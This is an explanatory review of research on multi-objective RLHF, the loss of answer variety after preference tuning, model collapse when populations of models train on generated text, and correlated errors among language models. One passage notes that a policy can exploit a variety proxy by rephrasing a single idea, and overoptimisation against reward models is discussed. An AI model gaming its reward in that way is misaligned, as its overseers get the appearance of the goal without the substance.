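Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the minimum to groups of people who want different things. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. Suppose 80% of labellers pick the more cheerful of two film reviews nine times out of ten, and the other 20% pick it one time in ten. The average is 74%, so the reward model scores cheerful reviews higher. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the resulting policy must fall short for a group with distinctive preferences, and their lower bound on the shortfall grows as the group's share of the population shrinks.

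Their method has three steps:

1. Start with several reward models and assign each labeller to the one that best predicts that person's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own labellers, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
3. Train the policy. At each update, find the group whose reward model gives the policy's answers the lowest average score, and improve the policy for that group, with the usual KL penalty.

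In a small test with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the simulated labellers wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was a fairly easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

The larger test used a model with 7 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to simulate the labellers. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's only 42.0%. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained policy's answers to the original model's, for three pairs of groups. Each cell gives the rate for both groups, with the minority second where the groups differed in size.

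| Pair of groups | MaxMin | Single reward model, equal groups | Single reward model, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The MaxMin reward models learned from groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the middle column. MaxMin's advantage there is mostly between one and three percentage points, and with only 50 test prompts, two points is about one prompt. Much of the larger gap in the last column may come from MaxMin's balanced data.

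The method is also sensitive to scale because it uses the minimum, so an engineer must put the groups' scores on a common scale before judging which group is worst off.

### Stopping at a threshold

Another approach is to stop rewarding each objective once raising its score further no longer helps. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call that score a "proxy point". They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one score for how closely the wording matched a reference reply and another for whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and variety.

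With training on either score alone, this evaluation rose until the score reached a certain value, its proxy point, and then fell. A surface fitted to the results for both scores together did not peak at the two separate proxy points. The paper attributes the difference to correlation between the scores. An engineer therefore can't find each threshold separately and expect the combination to work.

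Their method adjusts the weights of the scores during training. Let vᵢ be the policy's average score on objective i, θᵢ its threshold, and v₀ a reward for staying close to the starting model. The policy maximises

v₀ + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

while the weights μ₁ and μ₂ change in the opposite direction. A weight rises while its score is below the threshold and falls, but never below zero, once the score is above it. At zero, that objective no longer affects training, though its score may keep rising as a side effect of other improvements. A stricter version requires each score to equal its threshold. Its weights can become negative, and training then pushes a score that is too high back down.

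Moskovitz and colleagues report that keeping each score within its useful range improved results on their evaluation. However, they set the thresholds for those ranges by repeatedly checking against the same evaluation, so the method can't correct an error that the evaluation shares with the scores.

Dai and colleagues later adapted the constrained method to a single language-model reward model for comparison with their own. There it was used to counter overoptimisation rather than to balance objectives. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies training that maximises one main objective while keeping the others at or above a minimum. If the summariser had to maximise coverage with an accuracy of at least 5, it would choose B.

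### Choosing the balance after training

Thresholds and weights force the engineer to decide on a balance before training. Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, postpone that decision. They train one policy for each reward, all from the same pretrained model, and then average the policies' weights:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂, where λ₁ + λ₂ = 1

Changing λ₁ shifts the balance between objectives without further training. WARM uses similar arithmetic to merge reward models that estimate the same quantity, whereas a rewarded soup merges policies trained for different goals.

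The method relies on the merged policy scoring at least the weighted average of the separate policies' scores on every reward. If one policy scores (14, 0) on two rewards and another scores (0, 9), merging them with equal weights should give at least (7, 4.5). Ramé and colleagues prove that this holds approximately in a simplified setting where the policies' parameters remain close together. This is why the policies, like WARM's reward models, need a shared starting point.

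They tested this with LLaMA-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using one reward for the completeness of summaries and another for their factual accuracy. They compared the soup, which took two training runs, with separate policies trained for each weighting of the two rewards. For each method, they measured how far the full range of trade-offs fell short of an ideal point. The soup did about as well as the separate policies, with a shortfall of 0.367 against 0.340 on news articles and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts.

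A rewarded soup lets users choose how to balance two rewards, but it can't add an objective that nobody included or correct an error that both rewards share.

### Why preference tuning narrows the answers

None of these methods rewards a policy for giving varied answers, and the standard training objective works against variety. With the KL penalty, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

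π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting model writes two summaries equally often and β is 0.05. If one summary scores 0.1 higher, the ideal policy writes it about 7 times as often as the other. If it scores 0.5 higher, the policy writes it about 22,000 times as often. Combining several objectives into the reward r doesn't change this, since small differences in the combined score have the same effect.

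*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measured the narrowing by comparing a model trained only to imitate example summaries with one that then went through reinforcement learning, with β set to 0.05. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. The summaries from reinforcement learning were much less varied in wording and in meaning. A third measure, of how often summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference.

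The team also compared summaries of different posts and found a much smaller loss of variety. This still suggests that reinforcement learning pushes the model towards a certain style whatever the post. Best-of-16 sampling with the same kind of reward model produced summaries at least as varied across posts, in wording and meaning, as the imitation model's, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss.

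According to the formula, a heavier KL penalty should preserve variety, but in the experiments it reduced variety within each post and lowered quality. The formula describes an ideal policy that real training may not reach, so it is at best a partial explanation.

The preference-tuned models did better than the imitation models on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and their advantage in following instructions was largest on the hardest unfamiliar ones. The team's first tests on instruction following found no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because the measures suit short texts. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise reports that the effect of each training stage depends on whether variety is measured in the model's predictions for the next piece of text or among its finished answers.

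Reward models may make the narrowing worse by scoring equally good answers differently. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. Scores from reward models and language-model judges correlated less with people's average ratings when the answers were of similar quality. Some of that drop is statistical, since correlations tend to fall when the range of quality is narrow. But if a reward model scores one of two equally good answers slightly higher, the policy may nearly stop producing the other.

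### Can a mixture of models restore variety?

Asking several models would restore some variety if each had narrowed onto a different answer, but "Artificial Hivemind" found that answers from different models were nearly as similar as answers from a single model. Two models from the same company gave the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues warn that ensembles may not be truly diverse when their members have similar training.

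A short calculation shows how much mixing could help. If a system picks one of M models at random for each answer, two answers come from the same model with probability 1/M. The average similarity is then

(similarity within a model)/M + (similarity between models) × (1 − 1/M)

With values close to the measured ones, say 0.81 within a model and 0.76 between models, the average falls from 0.81 for a single model to 0.77 for five, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.76.

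If five models each compare time to a river in 80% of their answers, a random mixture of them also does so 80% of the time. If the models answer independently, a majority vote raises this to 94%, the chance that at least three of the five use the river. Mixing helps only if the models' most common answers differ. If two models never give each other's most common answer, an equal mixture gives each of those answers half as often as the model it came from.

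Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each question and found that they came from about 8 of the 25 models on average, which they read as a sign that the models are hard to tell apart. But Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were completely interchangeable, the answers would come from about 22 of them, so the models still differ to some extent. Nobody has measured what the number would be for 25 truly varied writers.

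The metaphor about time also exaggerates the problem, because time was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested. The river dominated even more in 43 of the original models, appearing in 90.2% of their answers, while weaving appeared in only 3.3%.

They also found that changing the prompt may diversify answers more than changing the model. When they told 15 models to answer as a poet known for startling images, the pooled answers spread over an estimated 120.2 independent directions in the space used to measure similarity, up from 43.7. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, and the team didn't test whether the answers were good.

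### Rewarding variety directly

A policy that gives two answers equally often, one of quality 10 and one of quality 8, has an average quality of 9. Variety lowers average quality unless the answers are equally good, so a training method that rewards variety must usually give up some of the original reward.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier methods that show this trade-off. One replaces the KL penalty with other measures of the distance between two distributions. This makes outputs more varied but less well matched to people's preferences, by an amount that depends on the measure. Another includes the similarity of outputs in the training signal to generate a wider range of test cases for finding a model's faults, which is useful because repeating a test case reveals no new faults.

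More recent methods, including *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), train for quality and variety together. Variety then becomes another objective with its own proxy, which a policy can also exploit. For example, if the proxy counts different wording as variety, the policy can earn the reward by rephrasing a single idea.

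## Do populations of models resist collapse when trained on generated data?

In experiments with small language models, several models that train on one another's output can deteriorate more slowly than a single model that trains on its own output. But a population doesn't prevent model collapse by itself. In the theory developed so far, its members stay accurate indefinitely only if their information traces back to real data or another source that doesn't degrade. Exchanging data also makes the models more alike, which makes the exchange less useful.

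### How rare cases vanish

Suppose a model memorises 100 sentences, 5 of which contain a rare word. It then writes 100 sentences by choosing at random from these, with repeats allowed. A second model memorises those and writes 100 for a third in the same way, and so on. The number of sentences with the rare word might go from 5 to 7, 4, 2, 1 and then 0, where it stays. The word has only a 0.6% chance of disappearing in a single round when five sentences contain it, but a 37% chance when only one does.

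The number of sentences containing the word can also drift upwards. Its average over many runs stays at 5, but only 0 and 100 are permanent, so every run eventually ends at one of them. The word must therefore vanish in 95% of runs and appear in every sentence in the other 5%. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, state the general result that a loop without real data converges on a single outcome, and that each outcome's probability of being the one that survives equals its original share.

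Larger datasets lose variety more slowly. If a share p of the sentences contains a given word, the chance that exactly one of two random draws contains it is 2p(1 − p). With N sentences, each round multiplies the expected value of this chance by 1 − 1/N, so it halves in about 69 rounds when N is 100 and about 693 when N is 1,000.

If twenty of these loops run separately, on average one ends with the rare word in every sentence and nineteen end without it. The population roughly keeps the original proportions, although no single model has any variety left. The word still has a 36% chance of disappearing from all twenty.

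Real models don't memorise perfectly, which adds two more sources of error. A model may be unable to represent the original distribution exactly, and training may not find the best fit the model could achieve. Larger samples don't remove these errors, and models of the same design may share them.

### Replacing data, keeping it and adding real data

The best-known demonstrations of model collapse, including that of Shumailov and colleagues, replaced the training data with model output at each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead added each generation's output to the real data and all the earlier output, and got a different result. Accumulating data can keep the error bounded but doesn't by itself improve the model, as Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*.

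To see why in a simple case, suppose each "model" is an estimate of an average, calculated from N measurements. Let the expected squared error of the first estimate, which uses real data, be 1 unit. The next model generates N measurements around that estimate, and its successor averages them.

If each batch replaces the last, every round adds another unit of error, so the error after t rounds is t. If all the data are kept, batch t makes up only 1/t of the total and adds 1/t² units. The error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If each new batch contains 10% real data, the estimate inherits 90% of the previous error, which is 81% in squared terms:

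error in round t = 0.81 × (error in round t − 1) + 1

This levels off at 1/0.19, or about 5.3.

The table also includes two populations of four models that pool their output and receive equal shares of it. In one population the four models split the N measurements, and in the other each model has its own N measurements.

| Arrangement | Error after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
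| One model, data replaced | 10 | 50 | no limit |
| Four models sharing the same amount of data | 13 | 53 | no limit |
| Four models with four times the data | 3.25 | 13.25 | no limit |
| One model, 10% real data each round | 4.62 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| One model, all data kept | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Dividing the data among the models increases the error here. The pool's error grows as fast as before, and each model adds more noise because its sample is smaller. Using four full-sized datasets slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Keeping all the data works best, but requires training on ever more data with no gain in accuracy. Ten batches of real measurements would have reduced the error to 0.1.

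An experiment with language models found that dividing a fixed amount of data among several models helped limit collapse. This suggests that sampling noise is not the only cause, because sampling noise alone would give no reason to divide the data.

### Dividing Wikipedia text among sixteen models

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, first released in December 2025, Damian Hodel and Jevin West studied populations of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models. Each population consisted of copies of one small pretrained model, either OPT-125M or GPT-2, both of which have about 125 million parameters. The text came from Wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Every population received the same total of about 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so each model in the population of 16 got about 50,000.

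The experiment had four steps:

1. Divide the text into equal parts that don't overlap, and fine-tune each copy on one part.
2. Show each copy the real passages from its part, 128 tokens at a time, and have it write the next 128.
3. Pool everything the copies write, shuffle it, and divide it equally among them.
4. Fine-tune each copy on its new share and return to step 2, for ten rounds of training in all.

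The copies used beam search, which looks for a likely continuation instead of drawing one at random. Rare continuations therefore disappeared mainly because beam search skipped them, not by chance, as in the example with 100 sentences.

After each round, Hodel and West measured the models' perplexity on real Wikitext2 passages kept for testing. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20. Hodel and West averaged perplexity over the models in a population, then over all the rounds so far. The population that is "best over ten rounds" has the lowest average perplexity across the run, but may not end with the best model.

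A single model did best at first, when it was trained on all of the real data. It kept the lowest average perplexity for three rounds with OPT-125M and two with GPT-2. Its perplexity then rose sharply, as did that of the two-model population. The sixteen-model population started out much worse but improved over the rounds. Over ten rounds, the four-model population had the best average perplexity in both model families. In OPT-125M runs extended to 20 rounds, the best number of models continued to rise.

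Larger models strengthened the effect. With OPT-350M, sixteen models did best over ten rounds. A single OPT-350M collapsed more severely than a single smaller model, but sixteen of them had lower perplexity than sixteen smaller ones in every round. The larger version of GPT-2 also did best with sixteen models. Since sixteen was the largest population tested, the best number could be higher. More data had a less consistent effect. With GPT-2, increasing the total to 2.1 million tokens lowered the best number of models.

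Two further tests made the training data more realistic. In one, real text replaced 10% of the generated text in each round. This lowered perplexity, mostly for the single model, so the gap between populations narrowed. But the best number of models still rose with the number of rounds, much as before.

The other test raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. A temperature of 0.5 had almost no effect. At 1.0, the single model did slightly better overall and the larger populations slightly worse. At 2.0, perplexity rose sharply in the early rounds, and the larger populations did much worse. Making the output more random therefore doesn't replace using a population of models, and it can make a population perform worse.

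### Was variety the cause?

Hodel and West measure a population's diversity with a formula from ecology:

D = exp(−Σ wₘ ln wₘ)

where wₘ is model m's share of the population. With equal shares, D is just the number of models. Unlike the effective number of members in an ensemble, it doesn't depend on how similar the models' outputs or errors are. The experiment therefore shows that the number of models and the division of data mattered, which isn't quite the same as showing that variety did.

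Dividing the data also reduces how much each model trains. A model in the largest population gets a sixteenth of the text in each round, so over ten rounds it processes less text than the single model does in its first round. It might deteriorate more slowly because it has trained on less generated data.

Hodel and West ran several controls that address part of this objection. A single model trained on smaller amounts of its own output had similar perplexity to one trained on the full amount, so less data can't be the whole explanation. Two identical models that each trained on the whole dataset still collapsed, so having more models isn't enough either. OPT-125M and GPT-2 each had lower perplexity when paired with the other than when paired with a copy of itself, although all the models started with the same real text. This is the clearest evidence that differences between models help, though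 it involves only two models.

Two other variations are harder to interpret. In the first, two models trained on different parts of Wikitext2 did better in every round than two models trained on the same part, but the first pair also had twice as much real text between them. In the second, one model was trained on Wikitext2 and another on the Penn Treebank, another text collection, and each was tested on its own kind of text. They did better than a single model trained and tested on both, even in the first round. This shows a benefit of specialisation, which can exist without any collapse.

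Overfitting is a more serious concern. Ten rounds of training, with five passes through the data in each, can damage a small model even if the text is real. When a single OPT-125M trained repeatedly on the same real text, its performance on the test passages fell about as much as when it trained on its own output. GPT-2 did worse when trained on its own output than on real text. Hodel and West conclude that overfitting is an important contributor but not the whole explanation. Some of the damage a population prevents may therefore come from ordinary overtraining rather than from information lost between generations.

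They propose an explanation that they call "effective data quality". It compares how far the training data are from the true distribution with how far the model already is:

δ = distance(training data, truth) − distance(model, truth)

Further training should help when δ is clearly negative and do harm when it is clearly positive. For example, a batch of generated text at a distance of 3 from the truth would help a model at a distance of 5 and harm one at a distance of 2. The same text can therefore be useless to the model that wrote it but useful to another model with different gaps.

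According to this hypothesis, a population gains because its models learn from each other's strengths and because each trains on less text once the text has become harmful. The controls support the first explanation more than the second, since a single model did no better when it trained on less text. The first explanation also fits another control, in which a fresh copy of OPT-125M reached about the same perplexity whether it trained on output from the single model or from the sixteen. The advantage of the sixteen models' output must therefore have depended on which model trained on it.

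The hypothesis is still a rough guide. A single distance can't show whether two models are wrong in the same direction, which matters if one is to correct the other. Lower perplexity also doesn't mean that variety survived. The spread of perplexities across passages was wider in larger populations, but it narrowed over the ten rounds in every population, including the one with sixteen models.

### Which networks of models collapse

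Hodel and West's models all trained on one shared pool of data. In practice, a model trains on the output of some models and not others, and *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, by Yuchen Wu, Kangjie Zhou and Weijie Su, shows that this pattern determines which models collapse. They draw it as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first's output. Sources of real data and models that have stopped training have no incoming arrows, and they are stable because they never change.

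They compare a model's error after t rounds, rₜ, with rₜ*, the error that the same method would have with the same amount of real data. The model collapses if

rₜ / rₜ* has no upper limit as t grows

To find the models that collapse, let A be the set of learning models that can't be reached from any stable source by following the arrows. Then

collapsing models = A, plus every model that can be reached from A

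Access to real data therefore does not protect a model that also learns, even indirectly, from a closed group of models with no stable source. For example, suppose three models train only on one another, and a fourth trains on 90% real data and 10% output from one of the three. All four collapse, because the three accumulate errors without limit and the fourth keeps taking in a fraction of them. Adding a hundred models to the closed group would not prevent this.

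A model can train entirely on generated data without collapsing if that data comes from models connected only to stable sources. This is why a small model can learn safely from a fixed larger one.

One extra connection can be enough to destabilise a network. Wu and colleagues simulated five models, one of which was fixed and supplied training data to the others. Over 50 rounds, no model's error exceeded five times what it would have been with real data. When they also trained the fixed model on data from one of the others, all five deteriorated and the largest error ratio passed 80, even though one model still received real data directly. Image generators trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

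The proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of statistical estimators, not language models. They also assume that each arrow represents at least a fixed share of the receiving model's data and that the datasets don't grow too quickly. Collapse is defined by behaviour in the very long run, so a model can collapse in this sense while its error is still small.

By this rule, Hodel and West's main population would be a closed group whether it had one model or sixteen, because after the first round it trained only on text its own members generated. Their runs with 10% real data would not be closed. The rule is consistent with their results, which cover at most 20 rounds, but it suggests that their populations may have delayed collapse rather than prevented it. The models also continued real passages in every round, a link to real text that the theory doesn't include.

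### How exchange makes models alike

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, study networks in which every model keeps its own source of real data. In each round, model i is trained to maximise

(fit to its own real data) + λᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (fit to model j's output)

Here λᵢ is the weight of generated data relative to real data, and wᵢⱼ is the share of the generated data that comes from model j. If λᵢ is 1, half the data are generated, and if it is 9, 90% are.

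They ask whether a network that has settled into a steady state will return to it after a small disturbance. The answer depends on how much each model amplifies the disturbances that reach it:

βᵢ = λᵢsᵢ / (αᵢ + λᵢ(αᵢ − Lᵢεᵢ))

The sensitivity sᵢ measures how strongly model i reacts to changes in the models it learns from, and αᵢ measures how firmly its real data hold it in place. The gap εᵢ is the distance between its real data and the output it receives, and Lᵢ measures how much that gap can weaken the hold. If αᵢ > Lᵢεᵢ for every model, the steady state is stable when the matrix with entries βᵢwᵢⱼ has a spectral radius below 1, which roughly means that disturbances shrink as they pass repeatedly through the network.

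For this condition to hold, the product of the βᵢwᵢⱼ values around every loop must also be below 1. Suppose two models get their generated training data only from each other, and one has a β of 0.5 and the other a β of 1.5. The product is 0.75, so disturbances die out. If the second model learned only from its own output, with the same β, the condition would fail. A model with a low β can therefore stabilise one that would be unstable alone, and this benefit of a population doesn't depend on averaging outputs.

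The same exchange reduces the differences between models. Wei and colleagues represent each model's output by its average position in a space of features, and measure diversity as the variance of these positions. If influence is mutual, every model has the same λ, and each fits its training mixture exactly, then

diversity of outputs ≤ diversity of real data / (1 + λμ₂)²

The number μ₂ measures how well connected the network is. It is 1 if every model draws equally on all the models, and close to 0 if the network consists of groups with few links between them. The table shows the largest share of the original diversity that can remain.

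| Network | Half the data generated | 90% generated |
|---|---|---|
| All models mixed equally (μ₂ = 1) | 25% | 1% |
| Weakly linked groups (μ₂ = 0.1) | 83% | 28% |

Hodel and West used complete mixing, which removes differences between models fastest. Every model benefits from the others at first, but the models gain less from each other later because they have become more alike. Weaker links between groups of models would preserve more variety but slow correction.

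Wei and colleagues tested four image generators on CIFAR-10, connected in different ways. A larger share of generated data made the images worse in every network. When the models had different real data, more generated data and denser connections generally made their outputs more alike. Models trained in isolation didn't become more alike, because they deteriorated in different ways. Diversity can therefore rise because models are failing, so it is not a goal in itself. Each experiment was run only once, and the theory assumes that a steady state exists, which is hard to prove for real models.

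### Drawing generated data from several models

A developer who trains only one model can still use text from several. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, studied a single model trained on text from multiple language models. Hodel and West include this work among methods that make the training data more varied, which they say can reduce collapse but in most experiments don't prevent it entirely.

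The graph condition suggests that several sources give lasting protection only if each is stable. Using several models may also add less variety than expected, since today's language models often give similar answers to open-ended questions. A separate problem from collapse is that a source model can pass on its own traits through the text it generates.

### Real data and verification as alternatives

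Adding real data addresses the cause of collapse more directly than adding models does, because it supplies information that the models have lost. In the example of estimating an average, a 10% share of real data was enough to bound the error. Hodel and West found that increasing the number of models mattered more than a 10% share of real text, but they compared only small models over a short run. Xie and Hu stress that the safe proportion of generated data depends on the task. A supply of real data is also hard to guarantee when generated text is difficult to recognise.

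Verification is a way to bring in outside information without collecting new data for every round. The model generates examples, a person or another model rejects the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest. Yi and colleagues analyse this for linear regression, where the aim is to estimate a set of coefficients θ*. The verifier has its own idea of the coefficients, θc, and accepts an example (x, y) if

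|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + a fixed allowance for noise

A smaller r makes the verifier stricter. Filtering reduces random error by removing examples that are far from the verifier's predictions, but it also introduces the verifier's bias. One round improves the model if the reduction in random error is larger than the effect of the added bias.

Yi and colleagues prove that, over many rounds with suitably chosen and growing amounts of verified data, the estimate converges on θc, the value the verifier believes is correct, however good or bad the original model was. The verifier's strictness affects only the speed of convergence. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier believes it is 11, the model starts at 7, and each round closes a fifth of the gap to the verifier's value. The estimate reaches about 9.95 after six rounds, then passes the true value and converges on 11. The final error of 1 is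 smaller than the original error of 3, but stopping after six rounds would have left an error of only about 0.05.

Yi and colleagues also tested verification on an image generator that started with only 500 handwritten digits. In each round, a second network kept the 10% of generated images that looked most real for each digit. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). After 40 rounds, the best version reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without verification, the images deteriorated badly.

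However, that verifier had trained on the 60,000 real images, so much of the improvement came indirectly from real data. Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains that levelled off early or even reversed. Real data also contributed indirectly in a test on news summaries, in which a language model with 135 million parameters trained for 15 rounds on the eighth of its summaries that best matched human-written ones. Its scores improved and then levelled off. Without this filtering, they fluctuated around the starting value, so retraining on generated text didn't cause visible collapse in this test.

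A population and a verifier can fail in related ways. If several verifiers shared a bias, the model would still converge on it. Filtering can also preserve quality but reduce variety, because rare cases can disappear even when every accepted example is good. Yi and colleagues suspect that their image verifier rejected too many of the harder, less typical digits. They also cite Ferbach and colleagues (2024), who found that repeatedly selecting the outputs with the highest reward drives a model towards producing only those outputs.

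## How alike are the errors of language models, and what does a vote among them gain?

Language models from different companies give the same wrong answer far more often than they would by picking wrong answers at random. A vote among several models is therefore usually more accurate than the average model in the group, but often no more accurate than the best one. Voting helps most when the models are about equally good and fail on different questions.

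### How to measure likeness

Counting how often two models agree is a misleading way to measure how similar their errors are, because models also agree when both are right. Two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counting how often the two wrong answers matched. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. The one run by the company HuggingFace covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

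| Leaderboard | Average match when both are wrong | Match if wrong answers were random | Pairs that match more than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 42.3% | 12.7% | 100% |
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% | 97.5% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because many multiple-choice questions include a tempting wrong option that two models with nothing in common might both choose.

Another approach is to subtract the agreement expected by chance. A common formula is

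likeness = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options. If they were independent and spread their errors evenly, they would agree on about 65% of questions. If they really agree on 80%, their likeness is 0.42. Two models that are each 95% accurate would agree on about 90% by chance, so if they agree on 92%, their likeness is only 0.17. The second pair agrees more often, but its errors are less alike.

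In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) developed CAPA, a measure of how alike models' errors are, and applied it to results from the HuggingFace leaderboard. CAPA adjusts for accuracy and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a confident shared mistake from a less confident one.

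Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average, the figure was about 74%. The same comparison on HuggingFace showed a smaller rise, from about 40% to 45%. Sharing a developer added 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. The two studies aren't fully independent, since both used HuggingFace's data. The trend may come partly from the questions, because accurate models fail mainly on hard ones, where the wrong options may be more tempting.

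Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so the models' agreement about them isn't necessarily an error.

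### Errors in forecasts and estimates

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

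That figure overstates how alike the models' mistakes are, because both models' errors include the same outcome. Suppose two people forecast the same coin tosses, and each says 50% plus an independent mistake with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each error, and the mistake contributes 0.04. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though their mistakes are unrelated.

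All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) studied Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and measured errors in powers of ten. The correlation between models in their average error on each question was 0.83. A few questions with extreme answers inflated this figure, and measures less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67.

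Subtracting the same true answer from both models' estimates can create a correlation here too. If every model answered "a million" to everything, their errors would match perfectly. The real models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which has a similar effect. But when Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the correlations were still 0.60 to 0.69, so the models also shared errors about particular questions.

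### Why separate models fail together

Models can make the same errors because they learned from the same text, because some questions are hard for any model, because the answer key is wrong, or because one model learned from another's output. The remedy depends on the cause. A model trained on different text might avoid some shared mistakes, but its correct answers would still be marked wrong wherever the answer key is wrong.

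Software engineers met the problem of hard inputs decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether 27 versions written separately from the same specification failed independently. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded systems, reports that each version went through a million tests, and quotes the conclusion that the results ruled out independence at the 99% confidence level.

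Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) add in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, which was whether versions fail independently.

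A short calculation shows that hard inputs are enough to produce this result. Let θ be the probability that a newly written version fails on a given input. It is higher for hard inputs. If two versions are independent once the input is fixed, then

chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence across all inputs would give only the first term. Any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common.

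For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails only on a tenth of those. Each version then fails on 1,000 inputs per million. If failures were independent across all inputs, a two-out-of-three vote would fail on about 3 per million. Because the failures are confined to the hard inputs, it fails on 280. The vote still prevents most failures, but it leaves far more than independence would suggest, even though the versions share no code or training data. In the real experiment, programmers may also have misread the specification in the same way.

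The question has become practical again because language models make it easy to produce extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with generating many programs from one specification.

Errors in an answer key can make models look more alike than they are. Suppose 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, and two good models give the true answer to those questions. The key then counts both as making the same mistake. These cases would make up 30% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 90%, but at most 6% for a model that scores 50%. This could explain part of why better models tend to make more similar errors. In the Fermi study, however, an audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible key errors, and removing them changed little.

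Other questions are unfair without being wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and examined the ten that the fewest models got right. Two of the ten depended on a document that the models hadn't received, and one on a court ruling from after their training data ended. Another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

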